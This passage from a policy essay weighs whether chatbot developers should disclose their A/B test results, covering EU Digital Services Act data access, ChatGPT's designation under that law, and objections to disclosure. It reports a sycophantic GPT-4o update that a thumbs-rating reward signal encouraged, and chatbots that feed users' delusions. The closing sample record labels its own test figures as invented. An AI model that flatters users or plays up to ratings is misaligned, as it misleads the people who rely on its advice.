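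American officials have also asked chatbot companies for information directly. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, a request closer to the HH case. Investigators may learn a lot this way, but the public sees the records only if officials release them or use them in court, and neither inquiry requires OpenAI to disclose future tests.

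### The European route to test results

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny*, provides two ways to access a company's internal tests.

Regulators can require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, and to provide the data they need to check whether it is obeying the law. They may use that data only for this check, and they must take account of trade secrets.

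Vetted researchers can ask for data through the national regulator in the country where the company has its European base. To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or what the company does to reduce them.

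At first, it was uncertain whether researchers could ask for A/B tests. Belli (2024), in *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA*, noticed that a draft of the detailed rules mentioned A/B tests in recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that precede the rules. This was the favorite part of the draft for Belli, who had advised the European Commission on the project, because platforms usually use such tests to decide whether to release a change.

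The wording moved to Recital 13 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which lists examples of data that researchers can request. These include data on testing new features before release, "the results of A/B tests", and changelogs, which are records of changes to a system. Changelogs would help with the problem that Bagchi and colleagues found in the 2020 Facebook study, where the company had altered its algorithm during the experiment.

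A recital helps regulators interpret the rules but doesn't by itself oblige a company to hand anything over, so Belli went too far in concluding that platforms "will have to share their data on experiments". Researchers still have to show that they need the particular results to study a particular risk.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an update made ChatGPT more likely to encourage delusions. The process would go roughly like this:

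1. The team applies to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. It can also apply through the regulator in its own country, which forwards the application.
2. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to send OpenAI a formal request or explain to the team why it won't. It can extend this period.
3. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also suggest another way to meet the request.
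4. The regulator decides within 15 days, unless the two sides try mediation first.
5. The team gets the data in whatever form the regulator has chosen. This could be a secure system where researchers can analyze the data but not take it away.

This process can take up to 150 working days, not counting extensions, according to *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025). That is about seven months, while OpenAI's major updates to GPT‑4o came about ten weeks apart. Researchers could use the process to learn from a bad update, but they wouldn't get the data in time to stop it.

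Van de Kerkhof describes another difficulty, which he calls the "data standoff". Researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what the company has. Companies must publish a catalog of their data, but it doesn't have to be complete. If OpenAI's catalog listed only "model evaluation results", the team might not know that OpenAI had compared heavy users with new ones. He also finds it unclear whether researchers can get internal policy documents. Employees' messages about HH's flattery would probably be at least as hard to get.

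Early experience has been mixed. Germany's regulator received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). But the research group AlgorithmWatch has obtained vetted access and is using it to study whether Google's AI search summaries take readers away from news sites. So researchers can use Article 40 to study an AI product, at least when it is part of a service the rules already cover.

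The larger limitation is that researchers can request only data that exists. If a company tested an update only on return visits and ratings, Article 40 doesn't make it ask users afterward what they believed. However, the rules mention individual records of what users saw and did. If OpenAI kept the test conversations and recorded which version each user had, researchers could estimate some of the effects it hadn't measured by looking for flattery in the replies and growing certainty in what users wrote.

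### How much of ChatGPT the European rules cover

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about 3.5 times the threshold.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. News reports disagree about the deadline. Politis' *EU Places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under Stricter DSA Rules* (2026) says the end of November, while PPC Land says the end of December. Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) says four months, but its summary says the end of November. November is probably a counting error, since it would allow only three months.

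The designation's scope is less clear. People use ChatGPT to search the web, but they also ask it about their marriages without triggering a search. The European Commission's full press release, reposted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. It adds that the Commission can investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system".

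According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's published EU figures count only the use of ChatGPT for search. This could support a narrow reading, in which the extra duties apply only to search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) give a precedent for this reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. But they also note that the ChatGPT decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions, and they think the chat function is arguably a related system.

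The broader reading seems better for a model update, because replacing the model changes the tone of answers that draw on the web as well as those that don't. An update like HH would alter the search engine even under the narrow reading, so a regulator could reasonably ask how OpenAI had tested it. OpenAI could more easily contest a request about conversations without a search.

The risk being studied must also be one that the law recognizes. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental well-being, effects on elections and public debate, and consumer protection, among others. A chatbot that encourages delusions fits the first, and a politically slanted chatbot fits the second. A chatbot that makes café planners 5 points too confident is a doubtful case that the Irish regulator would have to decide, although small errors across 159 million people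 could add up to many failed businesses.

OpenAI must also assess systemic risks every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) observes that this could be demanding for AI companies because their models change so often. But the company itself first judges which changes are critical. OpenAI expected users to find HH a fairly subtle change, so it might not have assessed that update's risks separately even if the duty had applied in April 2025.

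OpenAI could challenge its designation, as Amazon and Zalando have challenged theirs, but it would have little chance of winning on user numbers. In October 2026, the EU's General Court ruled in a case brought by the company behind Stripchat, an adult video site. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the court let the Commission reject a company's own estimate of its user numbers if the Commission gave adequate reasons. OpenAI would have a better chance arguing that a chatbot isn't a search engine.

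### The argument from good results

OpenAI decides how a billion people get advice about their health, relationships and work, and those people had no vote. A developer can defend this power by saying that it tests its changes and keeps the ones that leave users better off. OpenAI has used parts of this defense. It cited test users' positive response to explain the release of HH, and it later published figures showing that GPT‑5 was less sycophantic than GPT‑4o.

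If good results justify a developer's power, the people subject to that power need a way to check whether the results are good. They can't run the developer's tests themselves, so a developer that relies on this defense but keeps the evidence private is asking them to trust it.

A developer such as OpenAI can avoid this conclusion by arguing that ChatGPT is its product and that anyone who dislikes it can use Claude or Gemini. A restaurant, after all, may change its soup without publishing its taste test results. This argument is good for qualities that customers can judge for themselves, such as speed and humor, but poor for flattery. People won't leave a product because of an effect they haven't noticed, and some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the sycophantic chatbot as objective.

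Medicine is a closer comparison than soup, since patients often can't tell from their own experience whether a drug works. Drug companies therefore have to show trial results to regulators. But most ChatGPT conversations carry much less risk than taking a new drug, and changing a button's color carries almost none. The lower risk is a reason to limit disclosure to tests of behavior policies, but only a weak reason to have no disclosure at all.

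Good results wouldn't completely justify a developer's power either. Suppose a test showed that a new version made users 5 points more favorable to vaccination. Many people would welcome the effect, but others would say that a chatbot company shouldn't change anyone's mind about vaccines, even for the better. Publishing the result would let them argue about a known effect, and users who objected could switch to another chatbot, though it wouldn't settle who is right.

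Disclosure also helps other developers. In a May 2025 post, OpenAI reported that a reward signal based on thumbs ratings could contribute to flattery. Competitors could have learned more if OpenAI had also published the size of the effect, because a signal that doubles the rate of flattery calls for a different response from one that raises it by 10%.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies can reasonably object that results contain trade secrets. If a competitor learned that one training change had raised daily return by 2 points, it would know what to copy. Under the European Commission's regulation, commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing researchers access to data, but they can justify stricter security around that access. A public summary could also leave out how the models were trained and report only differences between versions, so readers would see that return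 had risen by 2 points without learning what share of users return. A summary of HH would have revealed little, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days and had itself named the thumbs signal.

The risk to privacy depends on how detailed the data is. An average for 100,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but averages for small groups, or for groups that differ by only a few people, can reveal more. Suppose a company publishes the average number of messages sent by 1,000 heavy users, and the average for the 999 of them who are adults. A reader can then calculate how many messages the one teenager sent. The company could prevent this by publishing results only for groups that have at least, say, 1,000 people and differ from each other by at least that many.

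Conversations need much more protection, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on Facebook. Van de Kerkhof points out that universities anywhere in the world can apply for data under Article 40, including those under pressure from their governments. Letting researchers download ChatGPT conversations would be a serious risk, so a regulator should require them to work inside a secure system and take away only totals and averages.

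Publishing test results might also teach others how to manipulate people. It is already well known that users liked HH's admiring tone, and in 2023 Chai published a method for keeping people talking. A test showing which argument best persuades undecided voters would be more dangerous to publish, but the public has a strong interest in knowing that a company ran it. The company could disclose the test's existence, size and overall effect, and show the argument's wording only to an auditor.

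Journalists and critics may misread noisy results. Suppose an update has no effect on anyone, and a company reports results for 20 separate groups of users. At the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one group will appear to be affected. If that group is teenagers, a newspaper may report that the chatbot harms teenagers. The company can make such mistakes less likely by publishing margins of error and a list, written before the test, of the main outcomes and groups.

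Companies can misuse chance results in the same way. A company that ran 20 tests of useless changes and published only the successes would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of finding at least one that seemed to help users. The results that companies choose to announce can already mislead readers, so keeping the rest private doesn't protect them from misunderstanding.

In the United States, companies can also argue that a duty to publish violates their freedom of speech. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark* made this argument against an earlier Minnesota bill, which also included daily limits on use and rules for ranking content. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require companies to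 disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome.

Courts don't accept every reporting duty. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X in its challenge to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law requiring companies to report how many users returned the next day would therefore be legally safer than one requiring them to report whether a chatbot was manipulative. A requirement to report sycophancy would fall somewhere in between, because a company has to decide what counts as sycophancy. A law could let each company use its own definition as long as the company published it.

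The most worrying objection to mandatory disclosure is that companies would test less. Criticism of Facebook's 2012 experiment already gives companies a reason not to look for harm, and requiring them to publish results could strengthen that reason. Minnesota's rule is especially easy to avoid because a company can exclude Minnesotans from its tests and lose less than 2 percent of its American sample.

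Companies probably wouldn't give up A/B tests altogether, because they need them to run their business. They would be more likely to drop measures of mood and belief, which they need less. A badly designed law could therefore discourage the measurements the public needs most.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring disclosure whenever a large developer releases a new behavior policy to all its users. The developer would report results for the same list of outcomes each time and write "not measured" for any it hadn't tested, so skipped tests would be visible. The law could also give a company that found a problem 90 days to fix it before publication, as security researchers often do when they find a software flaw.

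The EU rules give companies reasons both to measure effects and to avoid measuring them. A company that never measured an effect can truthfully tell researchers that it has no data. But the rules also require it to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has already researched emotional dependence with MIT, so it would be hard for the company to claim it had been diligent if it never measured dependence again.

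### Four forms of disclosure

| Form | What it adds | Main weakness | What it could have shown about HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone can read the main results and the reason for the decision | The company chooses what to emphasize | How much return and ratings rose, and that testers had doubts |
| Registry of tests | Outsiders know that a test took place even if its results look bad | A bare entry says little about harm | How many candidates OpenAI tested and what it planned to measure |
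| Confidential audit | An outside expert can check secret data and internal messages | The public has to trust the auditor | Whether staff had clearly warned about sycophancy |
| Researcher access | Independent experts can ask questions the company didn't ask | It is slow, and researchers may not know what data exists | Whether test users received more flattery and became more certain |

A registry works best if the company registers each test before it knows the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. A registry of every chatbot test would be useless, since Microsoft alone runs 100,000 experiments a year. But OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a registry of the tests for those updates would have had about 50 entries, even if OpenAI tested ten candidates for each.

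The DSA already requires yearly outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives examples of auditors who openly disagreed with the companies they examined. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as very low, while its auditor found that the company hadn't shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough.

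But auditors sometimes declined to judge the most disputed subjects. KPMG said it couldn't assess TikTok's protection of minors because regulators were investigating it, and Deloitte left out seven areas at the online marketplace Shein for a similar reason. If the Commission opened an investigation into ChatGPT's effects on mental health, OpenAI's auditor might also decline to assess them. Several companies also changed how they score risks from one year to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether anything has improved. A fixed format would keep the scores comparable across years.

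None of these forms of disclosure is enough alone, but a sensible combination wouldn't be very expensive. A developer could register each test of a behavior policy in advance, publish a summary when it releases the update, and let an auditor check the summary against the underlying data. Researchers would then know which tests to ask about, which would ease the data standoff. Small developers, perhaps those below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, could be exempt because they have less influence and would find the paperwork harder to afford.

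### A model record for the HH test

OpenAI published none of the figures that outsiders would need to judge its decision on HH. A useful record could fit on one page. In the example below, the warnings, the reason for release and the withdrawal come from accounts by OpenAI and its employees. The test's numbers and the details of how OpenAI ran it are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | HH and the GPT‑4o version then in use, with both system prompts. HH adds a thumbs-rating signal, memory changes and fresher data. OpenAI tested four other candidates at the same time. |
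| Groups | 200,000 randomly chosen accounts per version, free and paying |
| Duration | 14 days, with no change to either version |
| Next-day return | 0.8 percentage points higher with HH (95% interval 0.5 to 1.1) |
| Preference | Users chose HH's answer in 54% of 60,000 comparisons (53.6% to 54.4%) |
| Sycophantic replies | 6% with HH and 4% with the old version, a difference of 2 points (1.4 to 2.6), in 10,000 sampled replies per version |
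| Effects on beliefs | Not measured |
| Subgroup chosen in advance | In personal advice, 12% of HH's replies were sycophantic and 7% of the old version's, a difference of 5 points (3.2 to 6.8), in 2,000 replies per version |
| Staff concerns | Some hands-on testers said the model felt slightly off. Model Behavior staff objected to over-the-top validation. |
| Decision | Release to everyone, because users' responses outweighed the testers' doubts. The record gives the role of the person who approved it. |
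| Later changes | New system prompt after two days. Withdrawal began the day after that, because of sycophancy. |

With these numbers, readers could see how much extra sycophancy OpenAI had accepted in exchange for more return visits. HH would have produced about 2 million more sycophantic replies per 100 million. The effect was larger in personal advice, where flattery can do more harm. Someone might still defend the release, for example because HH was better at science and math, but they would have to argue that those gains were worth the extra flattery.

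The intervals matter as much as the averages. If OpenAI had sampled only 200 replies per version, the same 2-point difference in sycophancy would have had an interval of about −2.3 to 6.3 points. The company could then have said honestly that it didn't know whether HH was more sycophantic, and critics could have asked why it hadn't checked more replies before releasing the model to 500 million people.

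The entry on staff concerns is the most delicate, because if employees expect the public to read their objections, some will soften them or raise them only in person, and lawyers may want to edit the rest. The public record could give a short summary and the number of people who objected, without names, while an auditor read the original messages. An auditor could have helped resolve the disagreement over HH by checking what the Model Behavior team wrote in its Slack channel and when.

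OpenAI could have filled in most of this record in April 2025 without new research, because it knew which versions it had tested, how many people had received them and what it had decided. It would only have had to add the sycophancy score, and to run a survey if it wanted to replace "not measured" with a number.
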